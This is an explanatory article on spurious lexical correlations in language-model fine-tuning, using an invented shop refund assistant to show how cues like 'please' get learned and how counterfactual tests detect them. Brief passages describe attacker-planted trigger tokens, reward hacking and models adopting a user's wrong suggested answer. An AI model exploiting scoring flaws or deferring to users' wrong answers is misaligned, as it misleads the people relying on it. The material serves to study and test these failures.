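# Spurious lexical correlations in language model behaviour and their effect on fine-tuning

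## How training ties wording to responses

Spurious lexical correlations are associations between words and responses that hold in a language model's training data but that the task does not require. A language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text. Developers turn these programs into chatbots, coding tools and support assistants by training them further on examples of the behaviour they want. If those examples also share a word, phrase or fixed layout (a *lexical cue*), the model may produce the behaviour in response to the cue. It can still pass every test that its developers build from the same data, and problems appear when people word their requests differently.

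Suppose a shop trains a support assistant on its old chat logs. The shop's agents refunded every legitimate request (one with a valid receipt, made within the return period) and refused the rest. By coincidence, every legitimate request in the logs contains the word "please", and no other request does. The shop wants the assistant to learn to refund legitimate requests, but the logs fit the rule "refund when the text contains 'please'" just as well.

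### A probability for every response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

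P(response | wording) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x stands for the tokens of the input, and y₁, y₂ and so on stand for the tokens of the response. The model assigns every possible response a probability that depends on the exact text of x.

"Please refund order 1182" and "I'd like my money back for order 1182" make the same request, but they are different token sequences, so the model represents them differently from the first layer on. The model's architecture doesn't force the two resulting output distributions to match, so they are similar only to the extent that training has made them so.

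*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) expresses this as a formula. To a first approximation, the gap between the log probabilities that two equivalent prompts give to the same next token is at most how steeply the output changes with the model's internal state, multiplied by the distance between the two prompts' internal states. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, that distance grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, so the upper limit on the gap rose too. A higher limit does not prove a larger gap, but the measured sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which is better evidence that the distance contributes to the sensitivity. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters (the numbers, or weights, that training adjusts).

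Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites an earlier measurement of accuracy gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats that differ only in details such as separators, casing and spacing. In his own tests on four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst for all examples, and the interaction between phrasing and example accounted for 54% of the variability per example. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that reject correct answers in unexpected words. The two positions are partly compatible, because a new phrasing nearly always changes the probabilities but whether it changes the decision (refund or no refund) has to be measured separately.

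### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Word associations can form or shift at every stage of training, and the stages differ mainly in what the loss is computed from.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large collection of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open example from the Allen Institute for AI, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on selected data. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training increases the influence of any earlier word that improves the prediction, whether that word causes what follows or only tends to appear with it. In ordinary writing, "please" tends to appear in requests, and requests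 in courteous letters tend to get courteous replies, so a model probably has associations with "please" well before fine-tuning begins.

A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer it. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) describes such a model responding to an insult with publicity for a New Zealand band. But developers no longer leave all training in following instructions to later stages. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, so links between the form of an instruction and the form of an answer can start there.

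Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on pairs of prompts and example responses. The loss keeps its form, and now adds up over the tokens of the example response:

loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

For the shop, x is a customer's request and y is the agent's reply. Suppose one version of the assistant decides by whether the request is legitimate, and another by whether it contains "please". Each gives a probability of 0.99 to the decision its rule selects. In every log, both rules select the decision the agent made. The average loss on the decision, ignoring the rest of the reply, is therefore −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, for both versions, and more logs of the same kind would not distinguish them.

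| Request | In the logs? | "Refund if legitimate" | "Refund if 'please'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, with "please" | Yes | Refund | Refund |
| Not legitimate, without "please" | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Legitimate, without "please" | No | Refund | Refuse |
| Not legitimate, with "please" | No | Refuse | Refund |

The rules differ only in the bottom two rows, for which the loss contains no term. The rule the assistant learns therefore depends on factors outside the logs, such as what pretraining has already made easy to detect.

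Responses can also contain cues. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the fine-tuning loss, approximately, into the loss on the task and the loss on an accompanying trait given the task. Training lowers both. If the shop's agents opened every refund with an apology, the assistant learns to apologise as well as to handle the refund. The paper also argues that the more a trait surprises the pretrained model, the more strongly the second term changes the weights, so the model could learn an odd habit in the examples faster than a bland one.

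### Preferences and reinforcement learning

Example responses are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to judge a reply than to compose one. Preference tuning uses such judgements. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model named InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The team then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single score r(x, y), using this loss on each pair:

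loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred y) − r(x, rejected y) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. A comparison records which response won but not why. If the shop's reviewers choose between a reply that grants a refund and one that refuses it, a reward model that favours granting whenever the request contains "please" ranks every pair from the logs correctly, and so does one that checks whether the request is legitimate. Such judgements are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

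Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. Start from the goal of maximizing reward while staying close to a reference model, usually the one that SFT produced. The best possible model for that goal has a known form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

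Here π is the model's probability for a response, β sets how strongly the goal penalizes drift from the reference, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities, plus a term that contains Z(x). Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

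loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] )

This makes the engineering much simpler, but it doesn't help the shop, because the data still consists of pairs in which "please" and legitimacy go together.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, which are then scored. In the InstructGPT recipe, the reward model from the previous step supplied the score, and Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, β log(π_RL / π_SFT), to stop the model from over-exploiting flaws in the reward. Roughly, each update makes the tokens of a high-scoring response more likely and those of a low-scoring one less likely. A single score covers the whole response and doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it, or which part of the prompt made them appropriate. If SFT has already tied refunds to "please", the penalty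 also lowers the score for departing from that habit.

Many recent pipelines replace the learned reward with a fixed program, such as one that checks the answer to a sum. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the last of three steps, after SFT and DPO, and Ettinger and colleagues follow the same order. Even an exact checker can leave a spurious correlation in place. Suppose the shop has a program that looks up each order and scores the decision without error. Reinforcement learning explores different replies, but the requests still come from the logs. No impostor in the logs writes "please", so the checker never penalizes a refund to an impostor who does.

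### System prompts and chat templates

A deployed assistant receives more text than the user's message. The operator places an instruction called a system prompt before the conversation, such as "You are the support assistant of a shoe shop". Software then wraps each part of the text in a fixed pattern of markers, called a chat template, so that the model can distinguish the system prompt, the user's words and its own replies. The markers differ between model families. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reproduces the templates of Qwen, Llama 3 and Phi-3.5, each with the same short system prompt telling the model that it is a helpful assistant, and notes that some models' software automatically adds details such as the current date.

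All of this is part of the input x. If the shop puts the same system prompt on every log, the prompt accompanies every correct decision, and the logs contain no evidence about what the assistant should do without it. The assistant might apply the refund policy everywhere or mainly where that prompt appears. Templates can also shift behaviour. *As a Language Model* (2026) found that switching the chat template on or off changes the voice in which a model refers to itself, and cites earlier work in which the same switch changed how much models relied on documents supplied to them.

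### Tests that resemble the training data

Developers normally set aside a random part of their data and test on it. This is an in-distribution test, because the test cases come from the same source and process as the training cases. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ in some systematic way. If the shop sets aside a tenth of its logs, both refund rules score 100% on them. The rules give different results only on requests from the bottom half of the table, which the shop has to write itself or wait for customers to send.

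In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed the same problem with pictures. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to use location. They point out that the training pictures gave it no way to infer that people cared about shape.

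Developers who train a model twice on the same data may not get the same rule both times. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, the models performed equally well on held-out data but diverged on tests designed to probe specific behaviour. Two refund assistants trained on the same logs could differ in the same way without the difference appearing in the shop's own test scores.

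### Earlier findings in language inference

Much of the early evidence about words comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build large datasets, researchers showed premises to crowd workers and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67% right on the SNLI dataset and about 53% on its successor, MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. The classifier could do this without the premise because the workers' habits had left patterns in the hypotheses that correlated with the labels. The paper calls these patterns annotation artifacts. For example, workers often used "nobody",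 "no" or "never" when writing a contradiction.

Models that read both the premise and the hypothesis also relied on these traces. The best of three that Gururangan and colleagues retrained scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The second figure is still about twice the score from always guessing one label on the whole test set, so the model had learned more than artifacts. Other datasets had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) reports an earlier survey in which hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

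*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined a cue that spans both sentences, the overlap between their words. A model might treat a premise as implying any hypothesis made of the same words. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but it gives the same answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", where it is wrong. The MultiNLI training set contained 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so a model can learn a shortcut from an imperfect correlation, unlike the perfect one in the refund logs. The paper introduced a test set, HANS, in which this shortcut and two narrower versions of it give the wrong answer half the time. Four models that did well on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading model, were almost always right on HANS where the shortcut worked. Where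 it failed, most accuracies were below 10%, while chance would give 50%.

Most of the problem seems to come from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, equal to about 8% of the original training set, the same architectures mostly did very well on HANS, though BERT still failed completely on one type of sentence left out of the added examples. These results concern classifiers from 2018 and 2019. Researchers have since studied the question in models that follow instructions. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), for example, addresses spurious correlations in preference tuning.

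## What makes a correlation between words and responses spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from something that influences both. Machine learning researchers rarely use the word so strictly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. The most common objection to a correlation was that it would not hold in new data (44% of papers). The others were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could do harm (28%) and that a human would not use it (18%). Some papers gave more than one reason.

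These reasons can conflict. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so a model could use one to predict the other fairly well, although neither causes the other. Online posts that mention minority groups are more often abusive, and this remains true in new data, but a filter that relies on the mention will block harmless posts. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often depends on what the developer or user wants. Other researchers have looked for definitions that can be calculated or tested, but their definitions classify even ordinary words such as "amazing" and "not" differently.

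### When a single word predicts the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They start from the claim that meaning comes from words in combination. "Amazing" often appears in praise, but it can also follow "not" or belong to a sarcastic complaint, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They therefore treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. In a dataset that properly tests understanding, the following should hold for every word xᵢ and every label y:

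p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

With two labels, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" should be positive.

In real datasets, words correlate with labels because people write the examples. Gardner and colleagues model this as a writer who draws examples from a balanced source and, whenever a word appears with an unexpected label, discards the example with probability r. The share of the word's examples that carry the expected label is then 1 / (2 − r). If writers discard half of the negative examples that contain "amazing", about 67% of the remaining examples with that word are positive. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change that share, but it makes the correlation easier to detect.

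To detect it, they use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word carried no information. Take a word that appears in 100 examples, 70 of them positive, where p₀ is 0.5:

z = (0.70 − 0.50) / √(0.25 / 100) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

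For one word chosen in advance, chance would produce a value this high about three times in 100,000. But Gardner and colleagues tested some 28,000 words in the SNLI dataset, and in that many tests chance would produce about one such result. They corrected for this by dividing their accepted error rate of 1% by the number of words, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5, just above the value for the word in the example.

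A word's z depends on both the number of examples that contain it and the share of them that are positive. A word with 7 positive examples out of 10 has a z of only 1.3, while a word in 10,000 examples reaches 5 when just 52.5% of them are positive. The test therefore flags common words that lean only slightly toward one label. Earlier analyses missed these words because they ranked words by how much each one raised the probability of a label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z values for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

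Models seem to learn these leanings. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly tied to it with the 50 least tied to it. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

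One objection to this definition is that it counts too many correlations as spurious. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews, but they count it as spurious because they want to test whether a machine understands language. They also exempt some near-certain predictions. When a program has to decide whether a phrase beginning with "of" belongs to the verb "have" or to a nearby noun, English grammar almost determines the answer, so they don't count that correlation as an artifact. They based that exemption on knowledge of English and could not have made it from the z value alone.

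Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that the reasoning about single words should also apply to pairs of words and longer phrases, since context can reverse "very good" as easily as "good". But a dataset balanced for every combination would leave a model nothing to learn.

### When changing the word should change nothing

Another approach asks what would happen if the word were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start with everyday checks such as replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" and seeing whether a model's verdict on the review changes. They write the requirement as

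f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

where f is the model, Z is a property that should not influence its prediction, and X(z) is the text as it would have been with Z set to the value z and everything else left alone. In the refund example, Z is whether the customer writes "please". The shop's policy concerns receipts and dates, so adding or removing "please" leaves the right decision unchanged. An assistant whose decision changes anyway is relying on a spurious cue.

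Veitch and colleagues describe two ways an irrelevant property can predict the label. The first is a common cause. If people who review books are both more cheerful and more generous with "helpful" votes than people who review clothes, cheerful wording will predict helpfulness. The second is selection. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Genre will then predict the score in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

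Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used this idea to answer Gardner and colleagues. He built a toy language of sentences such as "the pizza was amazing", in which a number α controls how often each food appears with each sentiment:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

If α is 0.5, then 75% of the sentences about pizza are positive, so the word "pizza" predicts the label. This correlation is spurious because changing "pizza" to "sushi" in any of these sentences would not change the sentiment.

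The reverse can also happen. Suppose reviewers write "is delicious", "isn't disappointing", "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious" equally often. "Delicious" then appears in one positive phrase and one negative, and so does "isn't". Neither word predicts the sentiment by itself, so both satisfy the rule in *Competency Problems*, yet changing either one reverses the sentiment. Being uninformative about the label therefore doesn't imply being irrelevant to it, or vice versa.

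In Eisenstein's toy language, at least one word predicts the label unless all of the frequencies balance exactly, which would almost never happen in ordinary text. He suggests that people who clean datasets should concentrate on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label. He argues that a model that relies on "pizza" is more likely to fail in a new setting than one that relies on "delicious", because how often people praise pizza differs between groups, while the meaning of "delicious" is fairly stable.

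Invariance has difficulty with "not". Negation words were among the best-known artifacts in language inference, but removing "not" from a sentence usually does change the right answer. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, deal with this by measuring two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity applies to examples that have both the word and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if another word took its place.
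- The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither. It is the chance that putting the word in would produce the label.

The film title "Titanic" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency for sentiment, because a review of another film could use the same praise. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, and they admit that this makes nearly every word somewhat spurious, since context can modify almost anything. They argue that a model should sometimes depend on a single word. A good model has to depend on "not", but it is wrong to ignore the rest of the sentence and predict a negative label wherever "not" appears.

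Different words therefore need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the answer. An invariance test suits "Titanic" in most reviews, but not in one that calls another film "on a similar level as Titanic", where the verdict depends entirely on the title.

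### When a word leaves little doubt about the label

Work on injected tokens uses a definition that is simpler to calculate. Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, added dates, country names and web markup to training examples to see whether fine-tuned models would come to depend on them. They needed a formal description of such tokens and chose conditional entropy, which measures how much uncertainty about the label remains once one knows that a token is present:

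H(y | token) = −Σ p(y | token) log₂ p(y | token)

A set of tokens is spurious for a label, on this definition, if their entropy is far below that of all other tokens. With two labels, a token split evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit. At a 70/30 split the entropy is

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3) ≈ 0.88 bits

and at 99/1 it is about 0.08 bits. The word with a z value of 4 would hardly stand out here, because 0.88 is close to 1. Entropy picks out tokens that almost settle the label and passes over the slight leanings that concerned Gardner and colleagues.

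Entropy also doesn't reflect how often a token appears, so a token seen only twice, both times in positive reviews, has an entropy of zero. When Sekhsaria and colleagues examined four ordinary datasets, they excluded tokens that appeared in fewer than 50 examples and found few or no low-entropy tokens among the rest. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) includes frequency in its score, which combines how strongly a word or phrase points to a label with the logarithm of how often the two occur together. In SNLI, each of the 15 highest-scoring word pairs for contradiction appeared with that label more than 85% of the time.

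None of these counts can distinguish a meaningful word from an accidental one. Suppose every legitimate request in the shop's logs contains both "please" and "receipt attached", and no other request contains either. Both expressions have an entropy of zero, even though the receipt is part of the refund policy and courtesy isn't, because the calculation uses only the labels and the tokens. Sekhsaria and colleagues acknowledge that some links between tokens and labels are meaningful, and they limit their study to tokens they inserted themselves and therefore know to be irrelevant.

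The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) leaves a similar gap. It defines a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label in the training set but "non-predictive" of it. An associated attribute does predict the label within the training set, so "non-predictive" must refer to the task or to other data, and anyone using the definition has to specify which.

These formulas all assume a short list of labels, but free-text replies don't come from such a list. Sekhsaria and colleagues avoided free text because they could not clearly separate meaningful inputs from spurious ones. One practical solution is to reduce each reply to a decision or a trait, such as refund or refusal, and use that as the label.

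### Four hard cases

The definitions give different results when applied to the same four cases.

| Case | A single word should not predict the label | Changing a spurious cue leaves the right answer alone | A spurious token has unusually low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" in a film review | Spurious if it predicts praise | Not spurious, since "awful" would reverse the verdict | Suspect only if nearly all reviews with the word are positive |
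| "Kill" in a programming question | Spurious if it predicts refusal | Spurious, since "stop" would ask for the same help | Suspect if nearly all training requests with the word ended in refusal |
| A date in a correct answer | Spurious if it predicts correctness | Depends on the question | Suspect if nearly all answers with dates are correct |
| A system-prompt word meant to change behaviour | Spurious, since it predicts the behaviour | Not spurious, since the developer wants a change | Suspect, with an entropy near zero by design |

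Whether the correlation between "amazing" and a positive label counts as spurious depends on what the classifier is for. A film site that wants to sort reviews has good reason to use the word. A researcher testing whether a model understands reviews would prefer that the word didn't help. Even the film site needs the model to classify "hardly amazing" correctly, so it should still check whether "amazing" alone is enough to produce a positive label.

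A programmer who asks "How do I kill a Python process?" wants to stop a program. If a developer's safety examples use "kill" mostly in requests about violence, the word will predict refusal, and a model trained on them may refuse the programmer too. But the word does matter in "How do I kill my neighbour?", where replacing "kill" with "help" would change the right response. Because the word's relevance depends on the request, an average over the dataset is of little use in judging either one. The developer who writes the refusal policy decides which features of a request should affect the response. If the policy is about harm, the model has to identify what the user wants to kill.

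Dates are harder because one date has several features, such as its presence and its value. Suppose careful writers tend to add dates, so that answers with dates are more often correct. A good reply to "What is the capital of Brazil?" might be "Brasília, since 1960". Deleting the date leaves the reply correct, so the presence of a date is irrelevant to this question, but changing 1960 to 1860 makes the reply false. If the user had asked when Brasília became the capital, deleting the date would remove the answer. The question determines what the task requires, and the analyst has to state whether the cue is the presence of a date or its value.

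A date in a question can also change the correct answer. In 2022, Schwartz and Stanovsky gave the example "Who is the president of the U.S.?" The answer was Joe Biden without further context, Donald Trump if the context was the year 2019, and the fictional Josiah Bartlet if it was the first season of *The West Wing*. Sekhsaria and colleagues inserted randomly generated dates into film reviews, and these dates had no bearing on the verdict. Ignoring dates would be right for those reviews but would lead a model to wrong answers when the question about the president depends on a date.

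A developer can create the requirement through a system prompt. Suppose the shop trains its assistant to reply in one sentence whenever the system prompt contains "brief". The link is legitimate because the shop set it up and wants it to hold in use, and it would be just as legitimate if the shop had picked "walnut" instead. But the link should apply only to the system prompt. A customer who writes that "a brief stay in hospital" delayed the return has not asked for a shorter reply, so the assistant should ignore the word there. A count of the word across the whole input would not distinguish these two cases.

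Researchers have begun to delegate part of this judgement to language models. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. Each proposal comes with short code that checks any text for the pattern, and edited examples are later used to test whether a classifier depends on it. The method can cover far more patterns than a person would think of, but its first step relies on the language model's interpretation of what the task requires, which may differ from the developer's.

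### Similar failures with other causes

A model that has memorized a training example reproduces its response to that example, while a model that relies on a cue also applies it to examples it has never seen. Putting the cue into new requests can therefore tell the two apart. If adding "please" gets refunds approved for invented orders, memory of particular logs can't explain it. The boundary is less clear for very short texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a training set that consists of "very good", "very bad", "not good" and "not bad", in which no single word predicts the label. A model can get all four right by storing each pair of words with its label. It will then misjudge "not very good", because the stored pair "very good" has become a cue for praise.

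Because models are generally sensitive to prompt wording, a change in wording can shift the output even if the training data never linked that wording to a response. One can check for this by comparing the edit with others of similar size. If replacing "hello" with "hi" changes the refund rate as much as removing "please" does, and the logs contain no link between greetings and refunds, there is little reason to blame a learned association with "please". This check requires access to the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), which studied models that associate sentence structures with subject areas, calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because the researchers could not confirm that those models had trained on the dataset containing the association.

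A planted trigger is a cue that someone has added to control the model later. An accidental correlation may produce exactly the same behaviour. Sekhsaria and colleagues point out that careless cleaning can leave behind web markup that becomes tied to a label, and that an attacker can insert the same kind of token deliberately. To tell the two apart, one compares the training set with its original sources and finds out who or what added the token.

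Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. It can overlap with spurious correlation when the score comes from a reward model that has learned a spurious cue. *CARMO* (2024) represents such cues as features independent of the true reward and proves that no weighted sum of these features correlates with that reward, so a reward model gains nothing by combining them. A reliable judge can tell the two problems apart by rescoring the responses from training. If the model was reward hacking, some of the high-scoring responses will be bad. If the shop's assistant has merely tied refunds to "please", every refund it gave in training was right, and the errors appear only on requests unlike those in the logs.

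## Testing whether a wording causes a response

The shop can test whether its assistant relies on "please" by adding or removing the word and keeping the rest of the request the same. Its old logs contain no polite requests from impostors or curt requests from customers with valid receipts, so the shop has to write those itself.

### The four-cell test

The shop first names the intended feature, the one that should decide the response, which here is whether the request is legitimate under the refund policy. The suspected cue is the word "please", and the outcome is whether the assistant grants the refund. The shop then writes requests for all four combinations of legitimacy and "please" and records the refund rate for each. The figures below are invented.

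| | With "please" | Without "please" | Effect of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Not legitimate | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Effect of legitimacy | 0.25 | 0.25 | |

The average effect of the word comes from subtracting along each row:

[(0.95 − 0.30) + (0.70 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.65

The average effect of legitimacy comes from subtracting down each column:

[(0.95 − 0.70) + (0.30 − 0.05)] / 2 = 0.25

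The assistant has learned something about the policy, but "please" changes its decisions more than twice as much. An impostor who writes "please" gets a refund 70% of the time, and an honest customer who leaves it out gets one 30% of the time.

On the two combinations found in the logs, the assistant makes the right decision 95% of the time, so it would score 95% on a held-out sample of logs. On the other two combinations it is right only 30% of the time. In the logs, the refund rate falls by 0.90 from one kind of request to the other, but the word and the legitimacy change together, so the shop can't tell from the logs that the word accounts for 0.65 of that fall. If the shop tested only polite, legitimate requests, it would see a refund rate of 95% and have no reason to suspect a problem.

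In this example the word has the same effect in both rows, but that won't always happen. Suppose the assistant refunded polite impostors only 10% of the time. The word would then add 0.65 for legitimate requests and 0.05 for impostors, and the average of 0.35 would not match the effect in either group. The shop should therefore report all four rates along with the averages.

### Writing the requests

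Two requests that differ in one feature and are otherwise as alike as possible form a counterfactual pair. Starting from "Please refund order 1182. I've attached the receipt", the shop could write these versions:

| Version | Change | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund order 1182. I've attached the receipt." | Removes "please" | Measures the effect of the suspected cue |
| "I'd be grateful for a refund on order 1182. I've attached the receipt." | Removes "please" but stays polite | Separates the word from courtesy in general |
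| "Refund order 1182 today. I've attached the receipt." | Replaces "please" with an unrelated word | Measures the effect of an arbitrary edit |
| "Please refund order 1182. I never had a receipt." | Keeps "please" but breaks the policy | Measures the effect of legitimacy |

The second version belongs to a paraphrase set, a group of different wordings for the same request. If all the polite paraphrases get as many refunds as "please" does, the assistant is responding to courtesy and the shop has named the cue too narrowly. (Researchers also rephrase training prompts as a control, to see whether a behaviour depends on their exact wording.)

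The version with "today" is a placebo wording, which serves the same purpose as the earlier swap of "hello" for "hi". If "today" raises the refund rate by 0.10, the shop should compare the 0.65 for "please" with that 0.10, not zero. It should also try several placebos, because any one of them may have its own effect. "Today", for example, makes the request more urgent.

The position of a cue can matter too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied how an opening word can elicit step-by-step reasoning from a model without instruction training. The study inserted "Okay" at the start of each of a response's first six paragraphs in turn. At every position, the model's internal state at first moved toward the states associated with written-out reasoning, but the gain in accuracy depended on the word's position. The shop should therefore test "please" where its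 customers usually put it before testing it elsewhere.

An edit may also change the meaning along with the cue, which is a harder problem. Removing "please" makes a request sound like an order, which is harmless here because the policy ignores tone. Other features are more difficult to isolate. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or how formally they wrote. A second model looked for other differences between the versions, and this check eliminated 42% of the candidate attributes. The check was imperfect, since its ratings came within one point of human ratings only 80% of the time.

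Control edits can also help explain an effect. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one model, QwQ-32B, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description mentioned no languages. A follow-up control suggested the model was responding partly to an ethnic or cultural association, not only to the ability to speak another language.

### How many requests to test

The software picks each token by chance, so the assistant may grant a request once and refuse the same text the next time. Running a prompt repeatedly gives a better estimate of its refund rate, but it doesn't show whether other requests would be treated the same way. Sadrieh found that the best phrasing varies from example to example, so with one prompt per cell, the shop could mistake a quirk of that prompt for the effect of "please".

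An approximate 95% interval for a refund rate p, measured on n separate requests, is

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the rate of 0.30, the interval is 0.10 to 0.50 with 20 requests and 0.24 to 0.36 with 200. If the shop collects ten answers to each of 20 requests, it should average the answers to each request and calculate the interval from the 20 averages, because the 200 answers do not count as 200 requests in this formula.

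Pairs allow a more direct comparison. Suppose the shop writes 200 legitimate requests, each with and without "please". The assistant grants 132 only with the word, grants 2 only without it, and makes the same decision on both versions of the other 66. The grant rate is higher with "please" by (132 − 2) / 200 = 0.65 (95% interval about 0.58 to 0.72).

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, is used to judge whether a split as uneven as 132 to 2 could be due to chance. Arcuschin and colleagues used it with up to 2,500 inputs per attribute and one response to each version of an input. That many inputs let them detect differences of just 2 to 5 percentage points, which a test on a few dozen applications would miss. They also made the significance threshold stricter in proportion to the number of attributes, as Gardner and colleagues did for words.

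### Tracing the effect to the training data

The four-cell test shows that a word changes the assistant's decisions, but not where the assistant learned this response. Pretraining may already have linked courtesy with favourable replies. The shop can check by running the same requests on the model as it was before fine-tuning. If "please" raised the refund rate by 0.10 before fine-tuning and by 0.65 afterwards (again invented figures), fine-tuning added 0.55 to the effect. If the original model doesn't reliably answer requests, the shop can compare the probabilities that model assigns to a fixed refund reply and a fixed refusal. Developers can also measure what a wording elicits before fine-tuning to help them choose training prompts.

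*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) made this kind of comparison on Tulu 3, an open model. It used questions the model could answer correctly and added "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong answer. When the model answered knowledge questions without reasoning first, it adopted the wrong answer 88% of the time after DPO and 96% after the reinforcement learning that followed. On arithmetic, the rate rose from 79% to 90%. The paper argues that these later stages adjust a cue-following mechanism that pretraining has already produced. If so, a developer who tested only the finished model could wrongly blame the last stage for the whole effect.

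A before-and-after comparison measures everything fine-tuning changed. To find out whether the coincidence in the logs caused the change in the effect of "please", the shop has to change the logs and repeat the fine-tuning. It could delete "please" from every request, or reverse the pattern so that only illegitimate requests contain it. If deleting the word brings its effect back to 0.10 and reversing the pattern makes the effect negative, the model learned the association from the logs.

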